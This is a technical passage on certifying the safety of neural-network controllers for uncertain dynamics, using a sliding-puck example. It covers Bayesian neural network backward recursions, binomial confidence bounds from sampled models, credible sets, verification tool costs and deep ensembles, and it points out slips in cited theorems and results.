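where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of allowed actions and $R(q,k,u,i)$ is $\eta^n$ times the posterior mass of $H_i$ when the controller applies $u$ throughout the cell. The result is a table with one action per cell and time step. Wicker and colleagues call a controller that attains the highest possible $K_0$ maximally certified.

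Theorem 2, which states this recursion, has $v_i$ instead of $v_{i-1}$ as the factor in front of $R$, in both the 2021 paper and the 2024 journal version. This must be a slip, because the theorem also states that $K^*_0$ is a lower bound on $P_{reach}$, which is false with $v_i$. In the three-cell example, with thresholds 0, 0.8 and 1 and one step left, the weights $w=1$ and $w=0.5$ lead from the cell $[2,3)$ only to cells with the value 0, which belong to the interval from 0 to 0.8. Multiplying the mass of these weights, 0.95, by the upper end of that interval gives a supposed lower bound of 0.76, but the true probability is at most 0.05. The proof of Theorem 1 has the same slip in one line but gives the correct index at the end. Both algorithms use the lower value, $v_{i-1}$.

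Wicker and colleagues derive Theorem 2 from Bellman's principle of optimality, by which choosing the best action at each step, working backwards, gives the best controller. This works if a higher value at step $k+1$ never lowers a value at step $k$. The two-sided sets $H_i$ can violate this condition, since raising one cell's value above a threshold may cause a weight vector to straddle two intervals and no longer belong to any $H_i$. The resulting controller still has a valid bound, but it may not be the highest possible. Sorting weight vectors by their worst value makes the argument valid again.

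The maximally certified controller also may not be the one most likely to succeed. For the cell $[1,2)$ with one step left, the model above has a bound of 0.8 and a true probability of at least 0.85. If another action had a bound and a true probability of 0.82 everywhere in the cell, the recursion would choose it because its bound is higher. This trades some probability of success for behaviour that is easier to verify.

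Algorithm 2 does the search numerically. The puck's two force components each range from $-1$ to 1, and Wicker and colleagues cover this square with 100 candidate actions. For each cell, time step and candidate, the algorithm draws 250 networks from the posterior and encloses the next states under each network. It records the lowest cell value in each enclosure and averages the 250 results. The controller uses the candidate with the highest average for that cell and time step.

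An average over 250 sampled networks has a standard error of up to 0.03, and the highest of many such averages is likely to be too high by chance. If 100 equally good actions had independent errors of this size, the chosen action's average would exceed its true value by about 0.08. This does no harm if the average is used only to pick the action and Algorithm 1 then certifies the finished controller with a sound bound. But if that average became the cell's value, the recursion would carry the error back to every earlier time step.

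Searching a fixed list of actions is impractical when there are many of them, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of action components. For such cases Wicker and colleagues train a small neural network as the controller for each time step, again going backwards and starting from the network of the following step. Let $\mathbf{A}_k$ be the set of states with values of at least $p_t$ at the next step, and $\mathbf{R}_k$ the set with values of at most $1-p_t$, for a chosen probability $p_t$. If $\hat{y}$ is the combined prediction of several networks sampled from the posterior, training adjusts the controller's weights to increase

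$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(\hat{y},\mathbf{A}_k) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{dist}(\hat{y},\mathbf{R}_k).$$

This rewards the controller for steering towards high-value states and away from low-value ones. With $\alpha=0.25$, distance from the low-value states has three times the weight of closeness to the high-value ones. Wicker and colleagues call the expression a loss, but with these signs one has to maximise it. To make the controller robust, they train it on the worst starting state in a small neighbourhood, using bound propagation to compute a differentiable bound.

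The training objective provides no guarantee by itself, because a combined prediction can lie among the good states even when no single network's prediction does. Similarly, a Gaussian fitted to two groups of trajectories can have its centre in the obstacle. The guarantee comes from running the certification algorithm on the trained controller. The 2021 paper describes a more direct variant that uses gradient descent to raise the ordinary reward and the certified bound together, though it also finds only local improvements.

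### Results for learned and synthesised controllers

The later paper compares the two kinds of controller for the puck on three obstacle layouts. V1 is the single obstacle of the running example, V2 adds two obstacles that block off one side, and Zigzag has five interleaving triangles. The dynamics models are BNNs sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. "Coverage" is the share of states with a bound above zero.

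| Layout | Controller | Simulated success | Average bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| V1 | synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| V2 | learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| V2 | synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

Synthesis raises the average bound by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. Dividing the average bound by the coverage gives the average over covered states, which on V1 rises from 0.33 to 0.98. Coverage there grows by only about a quarter, so most of the gain comes from states that already had a weak bound. On Zigzag, most of the gain comes from states that previously had no bound. The learned controller has bounds on less than a fifth of the states, all close to 1, while the synthesised controller has bounds on 91 per cent of the states, with an average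 of 0.78.

The simulated success rate also rises, which a higher lower bound does not guarantee. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to how they train the learned controller. Its reward is the distance moved towards the goal minus a penalty for being near obstacles, so cutting through an obstacle is penalised but may still give a higher total reward than going around it. The recursion instead assigns the value 0 to any contact with an obstacle.

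Some of these averages are higher than the printed recursion allows. With $\eta=0.99$ and four state variables, the noise factor limits the bound of every cell outside the goal to 0.961, yet the covered states on V1 average 0.98. Goal cells, which have the value 1, could explain this only if they made up about a third of all states. More likely, the calculation left out the noise factor, as the average in Algorithm 2 does. The hovercraft's 0.971 in the 2021 table also exceeds the limit. The improvement from synthesis is much too large for this factor to explain, but the absolute values are probably not sound bounds for the stated noise model.

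### Controllers that exploit errors in the model

One objection from reinforcement learning to choosing a controller by its certified bound is that a search for the best controller under a learned model tends to find the places where the model is wrong in the controller's favour. *RENEW* (2026) describes this as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning, where the controller earns high returns from misestimated transitions that do not carry over to the real environment. If the BNN underestimated how far the puck slides near one corner of the obstacle, the synthesised controller might route the puck around that corner because it looks like a safe shortcut under the model.

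*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected reward of controller $\pi$ under the dynamics $T$. Two dynamics $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are controllers $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi),$$

so that the model prefers one controller and reality the other. If controllers may act differently at different time steps, every model that does not rank all controllers exactly as reality does is exploitable, apart from the trivial case in which all controllers are equally good. Synthesised controllers are of this time-dependent kind. The theorem assumes finitely many states and discounted rewards, which the puck doesn't quite fit, but the intuition carries over.

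This result shows that some pair of controllers is ranked in the wrong order, which does not by itself invalidate a certificate. A bound of 0.79 holds for the plant if the chosen controller succeeds at least 79 per cent of the time, even if another controller would have been better. Certificates become less reliable if the search tends to select controllers whose bounds are too high.

Averaging over the posterior gives some protection against this, because a shortcut that works under only a few of the plausible networks adds little to the bound. In the three-cell example, $w=1.5$ adds at most 0.05 to any bound. The recursion therefore avoids regions where the networks disagree, without a separate penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, identifies such estimates of epistemic uncertainty as the main way earlier work tried to limit exploitation.

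If the posterior were exact and the prior fit the plant, $P_{traj}$ would be the right degree of belief for any controller, because the search uses only the data and the model, and the posterior already takes the data into account. This would hold even for a controller chosen because its $P_{traj}$ is high. In practice the posterior is approximate. If an inference method is overconfident in some region, the networks make the same wrong prediction there, and nothing in the recursion steers the controller away. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that flawed posterior beliefs can make the computed probability of safety differ from the true one.

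Because the recursion maximises a bound on $P_{step}$, a search over controllers can also exploit differences between $P_{step}$ and $P_{traj}$. A route can have a high $P_{step}$ and a low $P_{traj}$ if a constant error in the estimated friction slowly carries the puck into a wall. The search may well select such a route over one that is safe under both.

Experiments under milder conditions have found little exploitation of model errors. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a controller trained on short simulated trajectories earned similar returns on the model and in the actual environment. The paper suggests that short simulations leave fewer opportunities to rely on the model's errors. Simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate for learning. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training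 runs with ten test episodes each. It attributes the close match to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step. A certificate for 50 steps has a much longer horizon. Its controller reacts to the puck's actual state at every step, but takes its actions from a table computed in advance on the model.

In their later paper, Wicker and colleagues do not update the BNN after synthesis, which leaves room for the controller to exploit the model. The data come from random actions and the learned controller, while the synthesised controller may take the puck to places that neither visited often. Wicker and colleagues point out that some synthesised actions make little sense in poorly explored areas, such as the lower right corner of V2. The simulated success rates of 0.94 and 1.00 would be evidence against exploitation if the trajectories ran on the plant, but the paper is inconsistent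 about whether they did. Since the puck's equations are known, one could easily settle this by running the synthesised controller on them from many starting cells and comparing the success rate in each cell with the bound. On a real machine, an engineer would also add these new trajectories to the data, refit the BNN and recompute the certificate, because the old posterior is based on the least data in the states that only the new controller visits.

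## Sampling whole models and counting the safe ones

The backward recursion bounds $P_{step}$, which treats the puck's friction as if it changed at every step. To get a bound for fixed but unknown dynamics, an engineer can draw one weight vector from the posterior, keep it for the whole horizon, and check the closed loop of the controller and that network. After many draws, the share of loops that pass estimates the posterior probability that the closed loop is safe. Each check involves an ordinary network with fixed weights, for which verification tools already exist.

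### What a count proves

Suppose for now that there is no process noise. From a given start, each weight vector then either meets the specification or fails it, and $P_{traj}$ is the posterior probability $s$ of the weights that meet it. The engineer draws $n$ weight vectors independently, and all $n$ loops pass. If $s$ were below some value $t$, this would happen with probability less than $t^n$. Choosing $t$ so that $t^n=\alpha$ gives

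$$s \ge \alpha^{1/n} \quad\text{with confidence } 1-\alpha.$$

With 299 safe draws, the bound is 0.99 at 95 per cent confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9999 per cent with the same bound takes only 1,375 safe draws, whereas raising the bound to 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995.

If $k$ of the $n$ loops fail, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of $t$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-t)^i\,t^{\,n-i}=\alpha.$$

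The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures when the safe fraction is $t$. Five failures in 500 draws give a lower bound of 0.979 on the safe fraction at 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives only 0.935 because it does not account for the safe count being close to its maximum.

These formulas require independent draws, but the puck's 500 HMC samples are dependent because each one starts from the one before. If they carry as much information as 100 independent draws, 500 passes give a lower bound of about 0.970 instead of 0.994. The engineer also has to fix $n$ in advance, since stopping when the count looks good makes the bound too high. A controller tuned on some sampled networks needs fresh draws for its certificate, just as a trained model needs a separate test set.

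The engineer can check each sampled network with a simulation, which covers one starting state, or with a verifier, which can prove safety for a whole cell of them. Verifiers sometimes return no answer, and the engineer should count those networks as failures. The bound is then lower than it could be, but still valid.

Testing many starting cells requires a correction. With 10,000 cells and 95 per cent confidence for each, up to 500 of the bounds could be wrong on average. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of cells (the Bonferroni correction) gives 95 per cent confidence that all the bounds hold together. A bound of 0.99 then requires 1,215 safe draws for 10,000 cells, instead of 299, and 1,673 for a million cells. The same draws can be used for every cell, because the correction does not require the tests to be independent.

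Counting a network as safe only if it is safe from every cell avoids the correction, but it bounds the probability that a network is safe from all cells at once, which can be much lower than the probability for any single cell. If 100 cells each fail under a separate 1 per cent of the posterior, each cell is safe with probability 0.99, but no network is safe from all of them.

### Noise within each model

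With process noise, a fixed network no longer passes or fails outright. It has a success probability $P_{reach}(w)$, which can differ from one weight vector to the next. There are now two layers of randomness, the draw of the model and the noise during the run, and a certificate can either average over both or keep them apart. Keeping them apart gives a two-level guarantee: with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, the plant is safe with probability at least $p$. In symbols,

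$$\Pr\nolimits_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[P_{reach}(w)\ge p\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Three posteriors with the same average show why the distinction matters:

| Posterior | $P_{traj}$ | Share of models with $P_{reach}(w)\ge 0.97$ | Chance of 100 runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model succeeds with probability 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Half succeed with probability 0.9, half always | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
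| 95 per cent always succeed, 5 per cent never | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The three cases are equally risky for a single run, but they differ for a machine that will run every day. In the first case, an accident within 100 runs is almost certain. In the third, either every run fails or none does, so a single test run on the real plant would show which is true. The same test would reveal almost nothing in the first case.

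A two-level guarantee implies $P_{traj}\ge p(1-\delta)$. The reverse implication is weaker. If the average success probability is $P_{traj}$, then at least a fraction $(P_{traj}-p)/(1-p)$ of the models, weighted by the posterior, succeed with probability $p$ or more. For example, an average of 0.95 implies only that at least half of the models succeed with probability 0.9 or more.

Estimating the average is simple. For each run, the engineer draws a new weight vector and simulates the loop once with noise, then counts the successes over many runs. Each run succeeds with probability $P_{traj}$, so the binomial bounds apply directly. The two-level guarantee takes more work because one has to establish $P_{reach}(w)\ge p$ separately for each sampled model. Doing this by simulation alone takes many runs. To show $P_{reach}(w)\ge0.95$ for 299 models with a total error probability of 0.01, each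 model needs 201 runs without a failure, or 60,099 runs in total. A plant that fails once in 10,000 runs on average would complete all of these without a failure only about once in 400 attempts. In practice, one has to allow some failures and do more runs.

A verifier that handles bounded disturbances is more efficient here. Over 50 steps, the puck's noise has 200 components, and with probability at least 0.99 all of them stay within $\pm4.06\sigma$. If the verifier proves the loop safe for every disturbance within those bounds, then $P_{reach}(w)\ge0.99$. If all 299 sampled networks pass, then with 95 per cent confidence, networks with $P_{reach}(w)\ge0.99$ make up at least 99 per cent of the posterior probability.

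Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, derive guarantees of this form for finite models whose transition probabilities depend on random parameters. They sample the parameters, compute each resulting model's success probability exactly with a model checker, and count the safe models. Under one theorem, the user may choose $p$ after seeing the results. For example, if the worst of 299 sampled models succeeds with probability 0.87, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 99 per cent of all models succeed with at least that probability.

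The main example from Badings and colleagues is a drone that carries a load through a valley. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters that describe the weather. From 5,000 sampled weather conditions, they conclude with 99.99 per cent confidence that on at least 90.6 per cent of days the drone can reach its target safely with probability at least 0.9. With winds that mostly blow north or west, the 90.6 per cent falls to about 77. The whole computation took 9.5 minutes. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of parameters, so a network with 554 weights would need no more samples than a model with two parameters.

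Unlike the puck, the drone has the advantage of observing the weather each day and flying the best route for it, so the 90.6 per cent does not apply to a single route chosen in advance. For a fixed controller, the same theorems apply to the closed loop, where no actions remain to be chosen.

For a threshold chosen beforehand, their bound is also lower than necessary. It replaces $\alpha$ in the Clopper-Pearson equation with $\alpha/n$, which isn't needed because the number of failures already has a binomial distribution. With two failures in ten samples and 90 per cent confidence, their bound is 0.388 and the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.55.

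### Counting in practice: digits and a simulated car

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied this idea to BNNs in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, though for image classifiers rather than control. They draw a network from the posterior, check whether any allowed change to an image can move its output by more than a set amount, and estimate the probability that one can. They ask for an error of at most 0.075 with 92.5 per cent confidence. A Chernoff bound, which here has the same form as Hoeffding's, requires

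$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\log\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

samples for an error $\theta$ and an error probability $\gamma$, or 292 in this case. Since each sample may need an expensive verification, they recompute the required number after every draw with a bound due to Massart, which is tighter when the probability is near 0 or 1. At most 181 samples are then enough if the probability is very likely above 0.9, and 171 if it is very likely below 0.1.

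An error of 0.075 is large for a safety claim. If all 292 networks passed, the Chernoff bound would give a lower bound of 0.925 on the safe fraction, whereas the formula $\alpha^{1/n}$ gives 0.991 at the same confidence.

The verified experiments used a network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes the digits one and seven. Cardelli and colleagues allowed changes only to a small part of each image because the verifier did not scale further. For a traffic-sign network with 4.3 million weights, they replaced the verifier with gradient-based attacks. A failed attack does not prove that the network is robust, so the count can overestimate the safe fraction, and no confidence bound corrects for this. Statistical verification of a digit image took about 120 seconds on average. The results also depended on the inference method. As the allowed change grew, the estimated robustness fell gradually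 with HMC but jumped from 1 to 0 with dropout.

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, count safe runs of a complete closed loop. The BNN is the controller, which steers a car in the CARLA driving simulator from camera images. They treat the simulator as a known plant. For each image, the controller picks the steering angle that is most probable under the posterior, so the action is a fixed function of the image. The runs therefore sample the randomness of the simulator and give a success probability $p$ for one closed loop, with no $\delta$ for uncertain dynamics.

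In one test, the car enters a roundabout and takes the first exit. The training data came from the simulator's autopilot at noon in clear weather, and the tests included other weather. The estimated probability of staying within the safety boundaries was 0.766 with HMC, 0.91 with variational inference and 0.58 with dropout, each with an error margin of 0.05. The Chernoff bound requires 738 runs for this margin at 95 per cent confidence. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, and its estimate rose to 0.87 when the rainy runs were excluded.

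In another test, the car approached a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead, in conditions unlike those of its training. It crashed every time. Michelmore and colleagues then added warnings based on the share of the posterior that agrees with the chosen steering angle. Below 70 per cent agreement the car slows down, and below 60 per cent it brakes and alerts the driver to take over. The estimated safety rose from 0.00 to 0.90. A car that stops counts as safe, so this increase does not show that the car reaches its goal more often. In familiar conditions, the car drove safely without alerting the driver, so the warnings were responding to unfamiliar conditions.

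### Verifying a credible set

The two-level guarantee can also be proved without sampling. One chooses a credible set (a set of parameter values with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$) and proves that the controller succeeds with probability at least $p$ for every value in it. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) uses such sets and a barrier function to show that trajectories of noise-free, continuous-time systems stay in a safe region with a chosen posterior probability.

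Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems*, treat systems with Gaussian noise. They plan on a nominal model and subtract a penalty for the mismatch. Suppose that the true parameter moves the mean of the next state by a distance $\Delta$, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The nominal and the true next-state distributions then share a probability mass of $2\Phi(-\Delta/2)$. On this shared part, the noise hides the mismatch, because one can pair each move of the true system with an identical move of the nominal one. Schön and colleagues count the rest as failure, so each step of the backward recursion loses

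$$1-2\,\Phi(-\Delta/2),$$

with $\Delta$ at its largest value over the set.

They test this on a linear system with two unknown parameters and on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear example, with one unknown parameter. For the linear system they report a loss of 0.051 per step, so a task that takes at least 20 steps would get no guarantee. This figure seems too low, because it matches noise with unit variance, but the stated variance is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.072. For the oscillator, they let the loss vary with the state, since it grows quickly away from the centre and using its worst value everywhere would make the bound useless.

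The argument carries over to neural networks in principle, because the weights enter only through $\Delta$, and bound propagation over a set of weights can bound $\Delta$ from above. In practice $\Delta$ would be too large. If $\sigma$ is 0.01 and some network in the set predicts a next state 0.02 away from the nominal one, the safety bound drops by 0.68 in a single step.

This gets worse as the number of weights grows. For linear Bayesian regression, *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) builds the credible set as an ellipsoid whose size comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter. A linear model of the puck has 24 parameters, and its 95 per cent ellipsoid extends 6.0 posterior standard deviations in each direction. With 554 weights, the ellipsoid extends 24.7. If a prediction depends linearly on the weights,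 95 per cent of its posterior lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, but the ellipsoid contains weights that shift it by 24.7 standard deviations. A weight box with the same posterior mass allows shifts of up to 92.

Sampling avoids this problem because it does not need to describe a set. Any credible set that passes must lie inside the set of all weights with $P_{reach}(w)\ge p$, and the count estimates the mass of that larger set directly. The credible set's advantage is that its proof takes the worst parameter at every step, so it also covers a plant whose parameters drift within the set during a run.

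### What one fixed loop costs to verify

Checking 299 sampled models takes 299 verifications, so the method is practical only if each verification is fast. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) timed six tools, including their own, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems with neural network controllers. On a workstation with a mid-range graphics card, CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose specifications hold, taking between 0.5 and 865 seconds each. No tool solved the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking task.

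The navigation problems resemble the puck's task most closely. A robot with four state variables has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 30 steps, starting anywhere in a small box. With an ordinary controller, CLIPPER took 865 seconds to check the system and CORA, an older tool, took 265. With a controller trained to resist disturbances, they took 106 and 7.4 seconds. At CORA's speeds, checking 299 models one after another would take 22 hours for the ordinary controller and 37 minutes for the robust one. Training the controller to resist disturbances therefore saves far more time than any refinement of the binomial bound.

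In these problems, the controller is the only network because known equations describe the plant. A sampled dynamics model adds a second network to the loop. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool for this case, DiffReach, which encloses all reachable states and runs on a graphics card. On a random dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units, DiffReach enclosed ten steps about 100 times faster than a method that bounds all steps jointly, with slightly looser bounds. Enclosing 100 steps took 0.14 seconds for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. At 0.14 seconds each, 299 models would take about 42 seconds.

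Such speed helps only if the enclosures stay tight enough to prove anything. When Shen and Chou tested trained controllers in continuous time over longer horizons, 42 per cent of the trajectories ended with infinitely large enclosures. Splitting the starting set reduced this to 24 per cent. Each such case counts as a failure in a count of safe models. Shen and Chou also note that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and they suggest adding calibrated error bounds. With a BNN, the differences between sampled networks are supposed to cover the error in the learned dynamics, but how well they can do so depends on the posterior.

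### Sampling compared with weight boxes

| | Weight boxes and backward recursion | Sampled models, each verified |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, for the stated posterior | Holds with a chosen confidence |
| Main losses | Improbable networks inside the boxes; worst cell at each step | Inconclusive verifications; finite sample |
| More weights | Wider boxes and looser predictions | Same number of samples, slower checks |
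| Starting states | All cells in one backward pass | One starting set per verification |
| Weight sampling | Per step | Per trajectory or per step |

Sampling can't make the bound certain, but extra draws can make a false bound very unlikely. For a bound of 0.99, about 1,100 more draws reduce the chance of a false bound from one in twenty to one in a million. Rare failures are a more serious problem, because a few hundred draws can easily miss a small set of dangerous weights. Proving a safe fraction of at least 0.999999 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million safe draws. A single weight box that extends six standard deviations either side of the mean holds that much of the puck's posterior, so one successful check would be enough. But the box would include many extreme networks, so the check would probably fail for a posterior of realistic width.

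The backward recursion is better suited to covering the whole state space. Verifying 1,215 models from each of 10,000 cells, at 7.4 seconds per check, would take nearly three years on one machine. Running the recursion once for each sampled network instead gives a lower bound on $P_{reach}(w)$ for every cell. The counting formulas, with the correction for many cells, turn these bounds into a two-level guarantee.

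Sampling can also handle either way of drawing the weights, whereas the backward recursion over weight boxes bounds only $P_{step}$. To bound $P_{step}$ by sampling, an engineer draws a separate weight vector for each of the $N$ steps, fixes the sequence, and verifies the loop that uses the vectors in order. The engineer can therefore bound both probabilities with the same tools and replace the informal comparison of simulated success rates with two confidence bounds.

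## Deep ensembles as a finite list of candidate plants

Drawing 299 independent weight vectors requires a posterior, and many engineers never compute one. Instead, they train a handful of networks, called a deep ensemble, on the same recordings and treat each network as a possible version of the plant. Verifying a controller against every network takes little computation and leaves no sampling error with respect to this list of candidates. It is harder to say what the result implies for a plant that is not on the list.

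### Five networks and their disagreement

Chua and colleagues give each of their five networks its own training set by drawing as many transitions as the recordings contain, with replacement. Each set then includes about 63 per cent of the distinct transitions, some of them several times. A network outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $s_j^2$ for each state variable $j$. Training adjusts the weights to lower

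$$\sum_j\left[\frac{(\bar{x}_j-\mu_j)^2}{s_j^2}+\log s_j^2\right],$$

added up over the recorded next states $\bar{x}$. A larger predicted variance lowers the penalty for an error, but the logarithm makes it costly where the prediction was good. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, skip the resampling, so their networks differ only through random starting weights and the random batches in which training uses the data.

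For one state variable, let member $b$ of an ensemble of $B$ predict the mean $\mu_b$ and the variance $s_b^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. The variance of the combined prediction is

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}s_b^2+\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose five networks predict mean next positions of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04 for the puck, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average variance is 0.0004 and the variance of the means is 0.0002, so the epistemic part is a third of the total variance.

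There are other measures of disagreement. Luo and Ma take the largest distance between two members' means, which is 0.04 here. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) takes the entropy of the combined distribution minus the average entropy of the members' distributions, which is zero when all members predict the same distribution. All of these measures compare the networks with each other, not with the plant.

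### Average, worst member and worst sequence

Let $P_b$ be the reach-avoid probability when member $b$ moves the state for the whole trajectory, with noise from its own output distribution. For a sequence $\beta=(b_1,\dots,b_N)$, let $P_\beta$ be the probability when member $b_k$ moves the state at step $k$. An engineer can then ask for a lower bound on any of three quantities:

$$P_{avg}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}P_b,\qquad P_{every}=\min_b P_b,\qquad P_{switch}=\min_\beta P_\beta.$$

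$P_{avg}$ is $P_{traj}$ with the posterior replaced by the list. $P_{every}$ is the success probability under the worst member. $P_{switch}$ is the success probability under the worst sequence of members, where the member can change arbitrarily at each step. They satisfy $P_{switch}\le P_{every}\le P_{avg}$, because the sequences include those that keep the same member throughout, and a minimum is at most an average. The gaps can be large. With five members, $P_{avg}$ can be 0.8 even if the puck never succeeds under one of them.

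Drawing a member at random at every step (TS1) averages $P_\beta$ over all sequences, so that probability is also at least $P_{switch}$.

Computing $P_{avg}$ or $P_{every}$ takes $B$ separate verifications. The switching question involves $B^N$ sequences, which for five members and 50 steps is about $9\times10^{34}$. Two shortcuts avoid listing them. With bounded noise or none, one can propagate a set of states through all the members at each step and continue from the union of the results. The exact union may break into $B^k$ pieces after $k$ steps, so in practice one encloses it in a single box, which needs only $BN=250$ propagations but is looser. With random noise, the backward recursion still works if it takes the worst member separately in every state:

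$$V_k(x)=\mathbf{1}_G(x)+\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,\min_b\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\,\big|\,x_k=x\big].$$

This lets the choice of member react to the noise, so the result is at most $P_{switch}$ and is still a valid bound.

The recursion is simple because the choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another. Researchers who study Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities call this property rectangularity. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that a finite list of models lacks it, because picking a model for one state fixes the model for all the others. An introduction with the same main title, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows that a recursion over states works for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors exactly when the set of models is rectangular.

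For a given controller, this can be handled by running a separate recursion for each member. Finding the controller with the highest $P_{every}$ is much harder. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) poses this problem for two finite models, each with its own required probability. The best controller may need to remember the past to work out which model is the right one. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate this with a deck that is missing one unknown card. A player who keeps drawing and reshuffling until all the other 51 cards have appeared can name the missing one. They prove that deciding whether the probability of success under every model can be made arbitrarily close to 1 takes polynomial time if the number of models is fixed, and is PSPACE-complete otherwise. Their algorithm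 for approximating the best $P_{every}$ needs doubly exponential space.

### Two safe members and an unsafe sequence

A noise-free system with two state variables $(x,y)$ shows how much the answers can differ. It starts at $(0,1)$ and is safe while $|x|$ and $|y|$ are both at most 10. Member A predicts that the next state is $(4y,0)$, and member B predicts $(0,4x)$.

Under A alone, the state moves from $(0,1)$ to $(4,0)$ and then to $(0,0)$, where it stays. Under B alone, it moves from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$ in one step. Both members are safe for any horizon. If A applies at the first step and B at the second, the state moves to $(4,0)$ and then to $(0,16)$, which is unsafe. Every other choice for the first two steps leads to $(0,0)$.

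| Choice of member | Probability of staying safe for two or more steps | Work for $B$ members and $N$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| One at random, then kept ($P_{avg}$) | 1 | $B$ verifications |
| The worst one, then kept ($P_{every}$) | 1 | $B$ verifications |
| A new one at random at each step | 0.75 | $B^N$ sequences, or a recursion |
| The worst sequence ($P_{switch}$) | 0 | $B^N$ sequences, or a recursion or union of sets |

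If the plant is exactly A or exactly B, the accident cannot happen, and the switching check rejects a good controller. Switching safety is the right requirement for a plant that can change between the members during a run, and it is also useful for a fixed plant that lies between them.

### How much five safe members prove

Suppose that the members were independent draws from the posterior. If 20 per cent of the plausible models were unsafe, all five members would still pass with probability $0.8^5\approx0.33$, and the check would miss the danger. Ruling out an unsafe share of 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires 29 members to pass, since 29 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n$ is below 0.05. By the binomial bound of the previous section, five passes show only that the safe share is at least 0.55 at the same confidence. Chua and colleagues found five members sufficient in all their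 experiments, but those experiments measured reward rather than safety.

The members of a real ensemble aren't independent draws from the posterior. Training stops near a peak of the likelihood, while most of the posterior's mass lies some way from any peak. The networks also share an architecture and most of their data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes keeping the members functionally different as the main difficulty with ensembles. In the extreme case, training always produces the same function, and five passes provide no more information than one. With an unsafe share of 20 per cent, all five members would then pass 80 per cent of the time.

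### Do ensembles approximate Bayesian inference?

In *Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Ensembles for Decision Making in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, Shahid, Robison and colleagues treat deep ensembles as an approximate Bayesian method. They regard an average over a few networks as a crude numerical estimate of the posterior predictive integral. Networks trained from different starting points settle on different peaks of the posterior, whereas a Gaussian from variational inference covers only one. Shahid and colleagues concede that the members do not capture the uncertainty around each peak. The turbulence paper also lists ensembles among the approximate Bayesian methods and mentions the anchored ensemble, a variant that ties each member to its own draw from the prior.

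The opposing view is that nothing in the procedure computes a posterior, so the average has no Bayesian meaning. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, report this as the common opinion and argue against it. They let the data choose the prior $\pi$ by maximising the marginal likelihood

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\left[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\right].$$

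The average likelihood under a prior can't exceed the maximum likelihood, so the best prior puts all its mass on weights that attain that maximum. The likelihood is constant on those weights, so by Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior. If every member of an ensemble attains the maximum, a prior with equal mass on each member is one such prior, and the ensemble's prediction is an exact Bayesian average under it.

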